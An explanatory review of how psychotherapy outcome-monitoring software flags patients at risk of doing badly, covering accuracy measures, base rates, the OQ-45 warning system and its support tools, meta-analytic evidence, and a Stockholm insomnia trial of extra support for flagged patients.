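# What a clinician should do when an algorithm flags a psychotherapy patient as likely to do badly

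## What a flag is and how often it is wrong

Some psychotherapy services ask patients to fill in a questionnaire before every session and use software to compare the answers with the records of earlier patients. If a patient is doing much worse than expected from those records, a warning appears beside the latest score. The therapist sees it before the session and has to decide whether to check that the answers are reliable, discuss the warning with the patient, add support, change the treatment, refer the patient elsewhere, or carry on as planned. A sensible choice depends on how often such warnings are right, which depends on how the software produces them and what it is predicting.

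Routine outcome monitoring is the usual name for regularly giving patients a standard questionnaire and feeding the scores back to the therapist, and often to the patient too. A flag is an algorithm's warning that a patient is likely to do badly. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, describe a clinic that uses both routinely, the Sentio Counseling Center, which offers low-fee online therapy in California. Clients answer the 45 questions of the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ-45) through a secure website before each session, and the clinic requires therapists to review the results before they begin. Nine of the eleven therapists in the study were master's students with no earlier clinical experience, so the person who receives a flag can evidently be a beginner, though they had weekly supervision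 and training in reading the scores.

### How software makes a flag

The flag is based on the patient's total score on the OQ-45 questionnaire. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 180, with higher totals meaning more distress. A total of 64 or more indicates clinically significant distress. A change of 14 points or more is larger than measurement error can explain, so a patient whose total has risen by at least 14 counts as having deteriorated.

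People who start therapy in a very bad state tend to follow a different course from people who start mildly distressed, so a single score does not show whether a patient is behind. The software also needs an expected treatment response, which is the course of symptoms predicted from the records of similar patients. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, De Jong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates one way of getting it with a case from the Trier Treatment Navigator, a German decision-support system. The software selects from an archive a set number of former patients who most closely resemble the present one (the "nearest neighbours") and draws the expected curve from how they changed. It also draws a failure boundary, the score beyond which progress counts as bad enough to warn about. In this case, the patient's score crossed the boundary at session 9, so the software raised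 a flag and the patient was "not on track" from then on.

In the Trier system, the boundary for a flag differs between patients and changes as therapy goes on (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024, *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*). A score that is unremarkable at the second session can therefore raise a flag at the ninth.

The number of flags a service sees depends largely on where the boundary is set. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* describes two options for MyLifeTracker, a questionnaire for young people on which a higher score is better. A yellow line runs one standard deviation below the expected course, so a client who falls under it is below the 16th percentile of expected change. A red line sits 18.27 points below the client's own starting score, which is the smallest drop that measurement error cannot explain. A client whose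 score stays the same can still cross the yellow line if similar clients improve. Because of where the yellow line is set, it will also flag roughly one client in six at any given point, regardless of how many will do badly.

The OQ-45 software assigns each patient one of four colours. White means the patient is functioning in the normal range, green means the rate of change is adequate, and yellow means it is inadequate. Red means the patient is behind the expected progress and at risk of dropping out early or of a negative outcome. The software can assign the colours using either rules that clinicians devised or statistically derived recovery curves, and the two methods may disagree about a patient.

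### What the flag is a prediction of

That red category combines two outcomes that call for rather different conversations, which is a good reason to check what any flag predicts.

Deterioration means that symptoms have worsened by more than measurement error. A therapist who expects it will want to find the cause, which could be the therapy itself. Lack of improvement is much more common and less alarming. The patient may be no worse than at the start but is still unwell at the end, and the natural response is to check whether the treatment is the right one, or is reaching the patient at the right strength. A dropout flag predicts that the patient will stop attending. The Trier system calculates this risk separately, at the start of therapy, and the useful response is to address what might keep the patient from coming back. Researchers have also trained models to predict suicide attempts,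 as *Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder* notes in its survey of earlier work. A flag for that outcome calls for a direct assessment of the patient's safety, without waiting for a review of the treatment plan.

Studies can define even one of these outcomes differently. Treatment failure means that a patient ends treatment without enough improvement, but studies differ on how much is enough. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, which describes a decision-support tool at the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Stockholm, defines success as a 50% reduction in symptoms or a final score under the clinical cut-off. For patients of the same clinic, Kravchenko (2026), in *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, accepted a 40% reduction for depression and panic disorder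 and 30% for social anxiety, or remission. A patient with social anxiety whose symptoms fell by a third but stayed above the cut-off would therefore count as a failure under the protocol's definition and a success under Kravchenko's.

### Before treatment and during it

Some models predict the outcome before the first session, using intake information such as diagnosis, severity, psychiatric history, education, employment and medication. Others use scores from the first weeks of treatment and update the prediction as new scores arrive. A prediction at intake could help the clinic choose the right level of care from the start, whereas a flag in week four comes after the patient has spent four weeks in a treatment that may not be working.

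Earlier predictions are less accurate. *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome* (Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions made at successive points for 6,695 patients of the Stockholm clinic. All had received twelve weeks of internet-delivered CBT (cognitive behavioural therapy as online modules with brief written support from a therapist). The best model's balanced accuracy, a measure explained below on which guessing gets 50%, was 71.8% at screening, 72.6% just before treatment and 80.7% by week four.

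There are two reasons to expect this. First, the outcome is a later reading on the same scale as the weekly scores, so a patient whose symptoms have halved by week four is already most of the way to a good result. Second, the early scores reflect things that nobody could have recorded at intake. Kravchenko lists whether the patient does the homework, how patient and therapist get on, differences between therapists, and events in the patient's life. *Making the most out of timeseries symptom data* (Hentati Isacsson, Zantvoort and colleagues, 2024) calls repeated symptom measures during treatment the strongest predictor of outcome.

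Complex software adds surprisingly little to these predictions. In the Stockholm comparison, an ordinary linear regression using only symptom scores, age and gender reached 77.8% at week four. The top figures also need some discounting, because the researchers estimated missing final scores for 1,017 patients. When they left those patients out, the best model fell to 76%. Later predictions would presumably be more accurate still, but they would leave less time to change the treatment, so the researchers chose week four of twelve as a compromise.

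### Measures of accuracy, with an invented example

Four measures recur in this literature.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the tool flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the bad outcome whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who would have the bad outcome if nothing were changed.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

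A therapist looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value. Developers more often report sensitivity and specificity, which can be very different from it. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 patients, of whom 8% will deteriorate, and uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 184 | 256 |
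| Not flagged | 8 | 736 | 744 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 patients, 80 will deteriorate, and the tool flags 72 of them (90%). It also flags 184 of the other 920 (20%). That makes 256 flagged patients, of whom 72 (28%) are flagged correctly. The other 184 are false alarms, patients who would have done well without any change in treatment. The 8 unflagged patients who deteriorate are missed cases.

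This tool's balanced accuracy is 85%, better than any model in this section achieves on real patients. The share of correct flags is low because of the base rate, not a fault in the tool. Patients who will not deteriorate outnumber the others by more than eleven to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If the same tool predicted an outcome that a third of patients have, about 69% of its flags would be correct. For something as rare as a suicide attempt, the share would be far below 28%.

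The flag is still informative. In the example, a flagged patient has a 28% chance of deteriorating, compared with 8% for patients in general and about 1% for unflagged patients. Whether 28% is enough to act on depends on the action. Asking the patient how things are going takes a few minutes and does little harm if the flag is wrong, as it is about three times in four. Moving the patient to another treatment because of a wrong flag could do more harm.

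The service could require stronger evidence before it raises a flag. Suppose a stricter boundary raises specificity to 95% and lowers sensitivity to 60%. False alarms would drop from 184 to 46, and about half of all flags would be right, but 32 patients would deteriorate without a flag instead of 8. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better prediction.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when few patients do badly. In the example, a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 92% of patients. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is why researchers prefer that measure. Either component of balanced accuracy can also mislead when reported alone. In *Can we Improve Prediction of Psychotherapy Outcomes Through Pretraining With Simulated Data?*, Jacobs, Voelkle and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of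 463 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder would respond to CBT. Their standard model correctly labelled 92% of the patients who responded but only 13% of those who did not, the group a flag is meant to find. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, just above the 50% expected by chance. Balanced accuracy was higher, at 65%, when the target was remission in the same patients.

False alarms are hard to count because therapists act on flags. If a therapist steps in and the patient recovers, the record looks exactly like a false alarm. An accurate count requires leaving flagged patients in unchanged treatment and waiting for the outcome. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*, could do this because a randomised trial of internet-delivered CBT for insomnia had kept about half of its flagged patients in the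 standard programme. Patients were classified in the fourth of nine weeks. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient's score on a 28-point insomnia scale had neither dropped by more than 7 points nor ended below 8.

Of 50 flagged patients with a known outcome, 32 went on to fail and 18 did not. Of 149 unflagged patients, 34 failed and 115 did well. So 64% of the flags were correct, more than twice the share in the invented example, largely because a third of these patients failed and failure was therefore common. Sensitivity was only 48%: the tool missed slightly more failures than it caught. Specificity was 86%, and balanced accuracy 67%. (The paper's own definition of balanced accuracy averages the shares of flagged and unflagged patients whom the tool classified correctly, which would give 71%. The 67% it reports matches the usual definition.)

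### How well current models do

Kravchenko's intake model is among the best documented of the recent ones. It uses data on 1,790 Stockholm patients with depression, panic disorder or social anxiety, and combines their screening answers with national registers of diagnoses, prescriptions, income and employment. The model was trained on patients treated up to 2017 and tested on the 356 most recent, which is closer to real use than a random split. The best version reached an AUC of 0.749.

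The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who improved a higher chance of improvement than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so 0.749 means that the model ranks about three in four such pairs correctly. The AUC measures only ranking, so a service that wanted flags would still have to choose a cut-off, with the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases as before.

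Kravchenko reports that comparable studies using only intake data reached between 0.57 and 0.71, so 0.749 is a good result for this kind of study. But it is the best result from seven models on one fairly small test set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.80. The same type of model scored 0.69 in cross-validation on the earlier patients. Adding genetic data did not improve the predictions. Diagnosis alone gave 0.625, because 81% of patients with panic disorder improved, compared with 52% of those with social anxiety.

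When Kravchenko refitted one of the models to predict only remission, the AUC was 0.828, and for only symptom reduction it was 0.685. Remission is easier to predict because patients who start with mild symptoms are closer to it, so the choice of target can make a model look much better. The clinic had also begun to accept more severe cases, and the share of patients who improved fell from 64% in the training data to 57% in the test data. As a result, all the models overestimated patients' chances of improving. A flag based on them would have missed some patients who needed it, so such models need continual checking and updating after installation.

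Models that work from recordings of sessions are at a much earlier stage. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used features of face, voice and wording from 106 sessions with 88 patients to predict nine questionnaire scales covering symptoms, well-being and mood. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was .406 when the researchers chose the best set-up separately for each scale, and .281 when they used one set-up for all. The second figure is the safer guide, because they trained some 380,000 configurations on so few recordings. A correlation of .28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. The questionnaires were also tied to individual sessions, and the study did not test whether the models could predict if a patient was better at the end of therapy.

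Faust and colleagues had more material, 751 sessions from 94 clients of the Sentio clinic, and used a simpler method. A language model rated each utterance from very negative to very positive, and they averaged the ratings for each session. Clients tended to speak more negatively in sessions where their OQ-45 distress scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.31 between sentiment and distress. Average sentiment also differed between the four alert colours, although under the clinician-devised rules clients with yellow alerts, rather than red, spoke most negatively. But clients had filled in the questionnaire before the same session, so the clinic already had a more precise measure of their distress before it could analyse the recording. The method might still help with clients who skip the questionnaire.

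Researchers have not settled how accurate a flag must be before a clinician should act on it. Forsell and colleagues propose a minimum of 67% balanced accuracy, because therapists in the insomnia trial helped patients using a classifier no better than that. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of online treatment for adolescents who injure themselves, found 67% accuracy for its model and 63% for clinicians, and concluded that neither was good enough for clinical use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Forsell and colleagues add that their benchmark assumes therapists can easily intensify the treatment, and that the consequences of each kind of error will differ between patient groups. A single minimum seems unlikely to suit both insomnia treatment, where sending an extra message takes little effort, and treatment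 for adolescents who injure themselves.

### No cause, no remedy, and a person who decides

Even a correct flag does not explain why the patient is likely to do badly. It gives only a probability, or a colour that stands for one, and a patient's scores can cross the boundary after a bereavement, a quarrel with the therapist, exercises the patient never tried, or a treatment that does not suit the problem. In the Trier case, the explanation for the flag at session 9 came from a further set of questionnaires, which pointed to the patient's motivation and goals and to the relationship with the therapist. Where no such tools are available, Barkham and colleagues recommend "clinical troubleshooting", in which the therapist looks for the obstacle, forms a hypothesis about it, changes something, and checks the next scores.

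The variables that predict a poor outcome do not necessarily cause it. In the insomnia data, patients who doubted the treatment or neglected the homework failed more often. A therapist may well be right to work on their involvement, but Forsell and colleagues point out that patients could instead become involved because they are already sleeping better. Nor does a poor prognosis in one treatment imply a better one in another. Kravchenko's model estimates a patient's chance of improving with internet-delivered CBT, but not the same patient's chance in face-to-face therapy, so it cannot support a recommendation to switch.

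These gaps are the practical reason to keep a human in the loop, meaning that software advises and a person decides. To do more than pass the advice on, the clinician must be able to examine what went into the flag, consider information the software lacks, and override the flag, meaning decide against what it or its manual calls for.

Checking the input comes first because patients may shape their questionnaire answers. McAleavey and colleagues cite interviews in which patients described doing this to steer the treatment or to manage the impression they made. In the insomnia trial, if a therapist's contact with a patient gave reason to think the data were faulty or untrustworthy, the therapist and supervisor could set the algorithm aside and classify the patient themselves. They did so for five patients and were right about four.

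For most patients, the algorithm also used the therapist's ratings of nine matters, including activity in treatment, attitude to homework and circumstances likely to disturb sleep. Cases that remained unclear were decided jointly with an insomnia expert. The therapists' ratings alone explained 16% of the variation in outcome, the patients' questionnaire answers alone explained 47%, and the two together explained 56%. The ratings therefore added information that the questionnaires had missed, but could not replace them.

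That is a reason to consult clinical judgement, but not to rely on it alone, because therapists are bad at foreseeing which of their patients will deteriorate. In the self-injury study, clinicians who felt sure of a prediction were right no more often than those who did not, and their accuracy did not improve with time. A therapist who overrides a flag therefore needs a reason that a colleague could check, such as a form the patient misread or a bad week with a known cause, not just certainty that the patient is doing fine.

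## Outcome Questionnaire alarms and the checklist of causes that goes with them

The group that built the OQ-45 produced the best-known evidence that therapists overlook patients who are getting worse. Michael Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University in Utah, began work on the questionnaire in 1992. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015), Lambert explains that the idea came from a consulting job with an American managed-care company. The company wanted to measure how patients fared, and to save money by having its case managers concentrate on those who were not responding. Lambert's group later sent warnings to therapists, and added a checklist of possible causes for the therapist to work through after a flag.

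### Forty therapists against an algorithm

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of an algorithm that used OQ-45 scores. For three weeks, 40 therapists at a university counselling centre, half of them trainees and half experienced, recorded after every session whether they thought the client was worse off than at the start of treatment and whether the client would end treatment worse off. The therapists knew about the comparison, how the study defined deterioration, and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate.

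The therapists made predictions about 550 clients, of whom 40 deteriorated. An 8% deterioration rate would imply about 44 such clients, but the therapists named only three. They were right about one, and that prediction came from a trainee. The algorithm correctly flagged 36 of the 40.

Lambert, in his *Presidential address* (2007), reports that the therapists correctly identified 16 clients as worse off than at the start of treatment, but did not expect those clients to be worse off at the end. They would have made much better predictions by assuming that a client who was already worse would stay worse.

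The comparison favoured the algorithm, because the study defined deterioration as a rise in OQ-45 scores, which the therapists could not see. Lambert acknowledges that a range of outcome measures from different sources would have made a better test. The study is good evidence that therapists need the scores, but weaker evidence about overriding flags, because a therapist who overrides one has seen the scores and may also have information that the software lacks.

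Later accounts of the study give different figures. Both of Lambert's articles give a sample of 550, but others put it at about 350. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy gives 550 clients but says that 7.6% deteriorated, whereas 40 out of 550 is 7.3%. The percentages would match if about 25 clients had no usable final score, but that is a guess.

The algorithm's success rate varies more, partly because it depends on when it is measured. According to the study's abstract, the algorithm had identified 85% of the deteriorating clients by their third session and 100% by the end of treatment. The 85% is the useful figure, because there is still time to act at session three. The 100% means little, since a client whose final score is far above the first will almost inevitably have crossed the failure boundary by the end of treatment. Lambert gave a figure of 77% for the three-week period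 in 2007 and 90% (the 36 out of 40) for the same period in 2015, without explaining the change.

None of these accounts gives the number of wrong flags. Lambert's address says only that false positives are "numerous", but its figures for the system's typical accuracy allow two estimates. About 20% of flagged patients deteriorate, and the system classifies about 80% of all patients correctly. If the 36 correct flags were 20% of the total, another 144 patients were flagged and did not deteriorate. If the system classified 80% of the 550 patients correctly, there were about 106 wrong flags. By these estimates, there were about three or four wrong flags for every correct one.

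Researchers outside Lambert's group found that therapists in ordinary practice also seemed to miss deterioration. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined records from another American university counselling centre, where clients filled in the OQ-45 but therapists received no systematic feedback. They read the therapists' notes on 70 sessions at which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. Only 15 of the notes recorded that the client was worse. Another six contained the OQ-45 score without comment, and two recorded an improvement. Even when scores had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session, just 13 of 41 notes mentioned it. Therapists may have noticed things that they did not write down, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem, but such omissions would have to be very common to explain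 all of it.

### How the colours came about

The many wrong flags follow from the way Lambert's group set the boundaries. They divided the records of 11,492 former patients into 50 bands by intake score, with at least 220 people in each. For each band they calculated an expected course of recovery and the range within which most patients stayed. A new patient gets a yellow flag when their score is among roughly the worst 15% for their band at that session, and a red flag when it is among the worst 10%. A yellow flag comes with advice to attend to the patient's progress, and a red flag with advice to consider a different course of action. Patients with either flag count as not on track.

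Lambert's group chose 10% for the red boundary because about 10% of patients deteriorate in psychotherapy. But the software applies the boundary at every session, so the number of patients who have crossed it at least once grows as treatment continues. According to Lambert, 20% to 40% of patients go off track at some point, depending on the clinic. Suppose 30 patients in 100 are flagged and 8 deteriorate. Even if all 8 were flagged, the other 22 flags would be wrong as predictions of deterioration.

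Lambert reports that once the algorithm has a patient's intake score and the change since then, adding diagnosis, age, sex, ethnicity, type of treatment or the therapist's experience makes little difference to its accuracy. The system's practical value is in identifying patients who are unlikely to deteriorate, since about 98% of those it leaves unflagged do not.

### The checklist

After a flag, the patient fills in a second questionnaire, the Assessment for Signal Clients. It takes about five minutes and has 40 items on four possible obstacles to progress: the therapeutic alliance (the working relationship between patient and therapist), motivation, social support, and stressful life events. There is no total score. Each area has its own cut-off, and so does each item, because Lambert's group found that single answers are more useful to therapists than area scores. For example, if a patient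 gives a low rating to "My therapist seems glad to see me," the therapist could change that at the start of the next session.

The clinical support tools consist of this questionnaire, a decision tree and a list of suggested interventions. The therapist first considers the alliance, then motivation, then social support and life events, and only after these a change to the treatment plan or a referral for medication. This order makes sense because a treatment can fail for reasons unrelated to its content. If the patient feels misunderstood, a new treatment from the same therapist may well run into the same problem, whereas repairing the relationship may allow the original plan to continue.

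The checklist's order does not reflect how common each problem is. The book chapter *Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 107 outpatients who were off track. Lack of social support was the most common problem, found in 29% of them, and it predicted deterioration better than anything else on the questionnaire, a result that a later study repeated. Problems with the alliance did not predict deterioration. Another study pointed to suicidality, motivation and life events. A therapist who finds nothing wrong with the alliance should therefore continue down the list rather than dismiss the flag because the relationship is good.

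In the same group of 107 patients, only 58% had a score beyond the cut-off in any of the four areas. For the other 42%, clinicians had at most a few individual answers to follow up. The alarm may have been false for some of these patients, and others may have had a problem that the questionnaire does not cover, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Without such a list, therapists tend to overlook the alliance and the client's motivation. Hatfield and colleagues examined the 21 notes in which the therapist had recorded either the deterioration or the score. Five mentioned a referral for medication, five a decision to carry on as before, and two social support. None mentioned a discussion of the alliance or motivation. The researchers also wrote to a national sample of 300 psychologists to ask what they usually do when a client gets worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 20 mentioned referral for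 medication, and only 11 mentioned discussing the deterioration with the client. With so few answers, the survey is no more than suggestive, but referral for medication, the last step on the checklist, was among the most common responses in both the notes and the survey.

### Clinical troubleshooting

The checklist covers possible obstacles to the patient's progress. To find out which one is real, the therapist still has to form a hypothesis, change something in the treatment, and check the next scores.

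One of Lambert's examples concerns a student who was about to marry and kept asking her therapist for his opinion on wedding gowns. He thought she was doing this to avoid her fears about marriage. Then the software flagged her, and her answers to the second questionnaire showed a problem with social support, so he reconsidered. Her parents disapproved of her fiancé, and whenever she asked her mother for advice about the wedding, her mother raised doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents. The flag showed only that something was wrong, and the questionnaire narrowed the possible causes, but he found the explanation in what he already knew about her.

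Barkham and colleagues follow a longer case, based on a real patient whom they call Samira. She was 22 and had post-traumatic stress disorder after an armed attack in her home, during which she lost a pregnancy. She had also developed compulsive cleaning. The plan was to treat the trauma first. At the second session she wanted help with her cleaning because it caused arguments with her boyfriend, and she and the therapist spent more than half the session on those arguments. Her anxiety score then fell slightly, so the discussion seemed useful.

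At session 5 her score rose past the failure boundary. The therapist showed her the graph and asked whether it matched how she had been feeling, what else was going on, and whether anything in the therapy was not working for her. Over the next sessions they hypothesized that cleaning kept the memory of the attack away, and that talking about cleaning in the sessions did the same. In sessions 8 to 12 they changed the plan so that she would spend less time cleaning, write an account of the trauma and read it over, set aside a fixed period for practical problems such as her debts, and do relaxing activities outside the house. Her anxiety fell slowly from session 13, and by session 16 her scores were returning to the expected range.

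Eight sessions passed between the flag and the start of steady improvement, so one bad week in the next scores is not enough reason to drop a new plan. A small improvement can also mislead, as Samira's anxiety had earlier dipped slightly under the wrong approach. Nor can a single case show that the change of plan caused the recovery. In the Brigham Young trials, flagged patients were on average about 10 points worse than at intake when the flag appeared. Those whose therapists were never told about the flag still improved afterwards, although they ended slightly worse off than they had begun. Because the software flags patients at a bad moment, some of them will get better whatever the therapist does.

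The therapist also has to decide how openly to discuss the flag. Lambert says many therapists apparently adjusted their approach without discussing the scores with the patient. Barkham and colleagues favour looking at the scores with the patient, and advise therapists to present a score as something the patient can confirm or dispute. Trials have not settled whether the patient should receive the warning directly. A written message to patients greatly improved results in one early study by Lambert's group, but had no effect when the group tried it again.

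### What happened to flagged patients

Lambert's group tested the flags by sending therapists the warnings for some of their patients and withholding them for others. The same therapists treated both groups, so a difference in results was unlikely to come from one group having better therapists. The table gives the results for flagged patients from Lambert's 2007 address, which covered five trials, and from *Maximizing Psychotherapy Outcome beyond Evidence-Based Medicine* (2017), which reviewed twelve.

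| Outcome of flagged patients | Usual care | Feedback alone | Feedback with support tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, five trials | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| Deteriorated, twelve trials | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| Recovered or improved, twelve trials | 20% | 35% | about 50% |

Shimokawa and colleagues (2010) combined the raw data from six of the group's studies and found similar results. In Lambert's account of the analysis, deterioration fell from 20.1% under usual care to 5.5% with feedback and support tools, and the share of patients with a good outcome rose from 22.3% to 55.5%.

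Under usual care, when nobody acted on the flag, about a fifth of flagged patients deteriorated, rather more than a fifth did well, and the remaining 58% or so ended treatment about where they had started. The flag was therefore wrong four times in five as a prediction of deterioration, but nearly four in five flagged patients left without enough improvement. A therapist who expects a flagged patient not to get worse will usually be correct, but may still be making a mistake by continuing treatment unchanged.

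Feedback made little difference to patients who were on track. For flagged patients it usually led to two or three more sessions, according to Lambert's address. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra therapy, which a clinic with a strict session limit could not provide.

The difference between the table's last two columns matters most for the checklist, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for feedback. Four of the six studies in the combined analysis randomly assigned patients to feedback or usual care, but Lambert does not report random assignment to the support tools. In two of the early trials, researchers encouraged therapists to use the tools with flagged patients, and Lambert describes the resulting group as patients whose therapists received feedback and *used* the tools. Those therapists may have been more conscientious than their colleagues, or may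 have used the tools for patients they thought they could help. Several of the studies also shared the same archived patients as a comparison group, so their results are not independent.

### Why the larger reviews find smaller effects

Later meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, express the benefit as an effect size, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. OQ-45 scores among American outpatients have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so an effect of 0.15 is about 4 points on the questionnaire and an effect of 0.36 is about 9. Both are smaller than the 14-point rise that counts as deterioration in a single patient.

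| Meta-analysis | All patients | Flagged patients | Flagged patients, with support tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues, 2010 | – | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2018 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| De Jong and colleagues, 2021 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Rognstad and colleagues, 2022 | 0.14 | 0.29 | – |

Barkham and colleagues report all these figures and give most space to the largest analysis, which covers 58 studies and 21,699 patients. De Jong and colleagues, who conducted it, had not developed a feedback system. Rognstad and colleagues included only randomised trials. The overall effect is small but consistent. Of two patients picked at random, one from each group, the one whose therapist received feedback would have the better result about 54 times in 100. With an effect of 0.36, the figure would be about 60 in 100.

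For flagged patients, De Jong and colleagues found an effect of 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 when they also saw the expected course, and 0.36 when they had support tools as well. These figures come from different sets of studies, which also differed in their patients, clinics and researchers, although Barkham and colleagues present them as a comparison between patients with and without the tools. The advantage of the checklist is therefore an inference across studies, and it is unclear from this comparison how much of it comes from the checklist itself.

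The analysis also casts doubt on the large fall in deterioration in the Brigham Young trials. In 26 studies with 10,413 patients, feedback did not significantly change the share who deteriorated, and studies with support tools did no better on this outcome than those that showed the expected course without them. These figures include on-track patients, few of whom deteriorate anyway, so the analysis could have missed a benefit among flagged patients. Feedback reduced dropout from 24.5% to 20.9%.

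Three features of a study go with a smaller effect, and each has more than one possible explanation.

The effect was 0.19 when researchers measured the outcome with the same questionnaire therapists used for feedback, and 0.08 when they used a different one. A therapist who sees the OQ-45 every week may concentrate on the problems it lists, and a patient who knows the therapist will read the answers may answer more favourably. Either would improve the score by more than it improved the patient's life. A fairer interpretation of part of the gap is that some feedback questionnaires are more sensitive to change and detect real improvements that others miss.

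The effect of feedback was smaller in newer studies, by about 0.02 for each year after 2001. The early trials were mostly in American university counselling centres, often the same one, while later researchers tried feedback with other patients in other countries. Usual care has also changed, and in some newer studies the comparison group also had some form of outcome monitoring. When De Jong and colleagues excluded those studies, the effect for flagged patients rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

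Studies that the system's developer co-authored found an effect of 0.21, against 0.12 for the others. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller. Developers have reasons to hope for a good result, and Lambert's are partly financial, since he discloses that he is a partner in the company that owns and sells the OQ software. Even an honest researcher's hopes can affect which patients they compare and which outcomes get attention. But developers may also get better results because they train therapists properly and make sure the therapists use the system. In a trial by Brattland and colleagues, therapists attended monthly meetings and regular workshops on using feedback, and patients who joined towards the end had considerably better results than those who joined at the start.

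These explanations overlap, because many of the early studies were also American, had a developer among the authors and used the feedback questionnaire to measure the outcome. Reducing the estimated effect separately for each would count the same weakness several times. Even in the twelve trials that Lambert lists in 2015, feedback with support tools had larger effects for flagged patients at the Brigham Young counselling centre, between 0.70 and 0.75, than in the four trials that used the tools elsewhere, where the effects ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. Lambert argues that feedback makes more difference than the choice between two established therapies, which usually has an effect between 0 and 0.20. But De Jong and colleagues' figure for flagged patients falls within that range, and only their figure for the support tools exceeds it.

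However, the benefit has also appeared under stricter conditions. Bovendeerd and colleagues (2022), who had not developed the system they were testing, ran one of the few trials that De Jong and colleagues placed in the lowest category for risk of bias. It included 1,733 Dutch patients, mostly with mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Therapists received feedback from a different, shorter questionnaire, so the OQ-45 could serve as an independent measure. After a year, patients in the feedback group had improved by 24.9 points on the OQ-45, compared with 19.6 in the other group. Two other trials in that category found no benefit. One of them, which gave therapists the warnings without any support tools, found harm among the most severely ill patients.

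## Extra support for half of the flagged patients in a Stockholm insomnia trial

In the OQ-45 trials, researchers randomly decided whether a therapist would see the warnings, and mostly let the therapist choose how to respond. Such trials cannot separate the benefit of knowing about a flag from the benefit of acting on it. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2019), in *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures*, tested the effect of acting on a flag. They flagged patients in an online insomnia course, told the therapists about every flag, and randomly chose half of the flagged patients to receive extra support while the other half continued as before.

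The algorithm flagged every patient in this comparison, and every therapist knew this, so a difference in results should come from the extra support. Some flagged patients recover whatever the therapist does, but that should happen equally often in both halves.

### How the trial worked

The trial took place at the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Stockholm and included 251 adults who had sought treatment themselves. The nine-week course relied mainly on sleep restriction, in which patients limit their time in bed to roughly the hours they sleep, and stimulus control, which teaches them to associate the bed with sleep. Patients read a chapter about once a week, kept a sleep diary and sent in homework. Their therapists replied in writing and were supposed to spend at most 15 minutes a week on each patient.

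Of the 25 therapists, thirteen were licensed psychologists, with a median of a year and a half since qualifying, and twelve were final-year students. All were new to online insomnia treatment and received half a day of training, followed by weekly group supervision. Patients did no better with licensed psychologists than with students.

In week 4, the therapists entered each patient's data into a spreadsheet that classified the patient. By then, a patient who was keeping up should have started sleep restriction, and five weeks remained to help the others. The procedure flagged 102 patients (41%). Sealed envelopes prepared by an independent person assigned 51 of them to adapted treatment and 51 to unchanged treatment. The patients knew that they would have an extra assessment in week 4, but not that it would classify them or that a random draw would follow.

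In *Adaptive Treatment Strategies in Internet-delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a doctoral thesis on this trial and three related studies, Forsell (2020) admits that predicting a poor outcome and then giving half of the flagged patients no extra support was ethically problematic. Forsell defends the decision by arguing that nobody yet knew whether the flags were right or whether extra support would help. Everyone also received a well-tested treatment that was hard to find in Sweden at the time.

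### The telephone interview and the adaptations

Right after the draw, the therapist phoned each patient in the adapted group for a semi-structured interview of about 30 minutes. They discussed what was making the treatment difficult and agreed on changes. The interview had the same purpose as Lambert's checklist. The trial's *Data Supplement for Forsell et al., Proof of Concept* suggests it was necessary, because therapists often discovered the real problem only during the call.

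The supplement describes four invented but typical cases. One patient found the website cumbersome and had a computer only at work. The therapist posted printed chapters and phoned for ten minutes every Friday, so the patient needed to log on only for the weekly questionnaire. Another could not work out the permitted hours in bed, so the therapist calculated them from a paper diary that the patient read out over the phone. A third, terrified that sleep restriction would cause a collapse, met an insomnia expert for reassurance and then received encouraging text messages several times a week.

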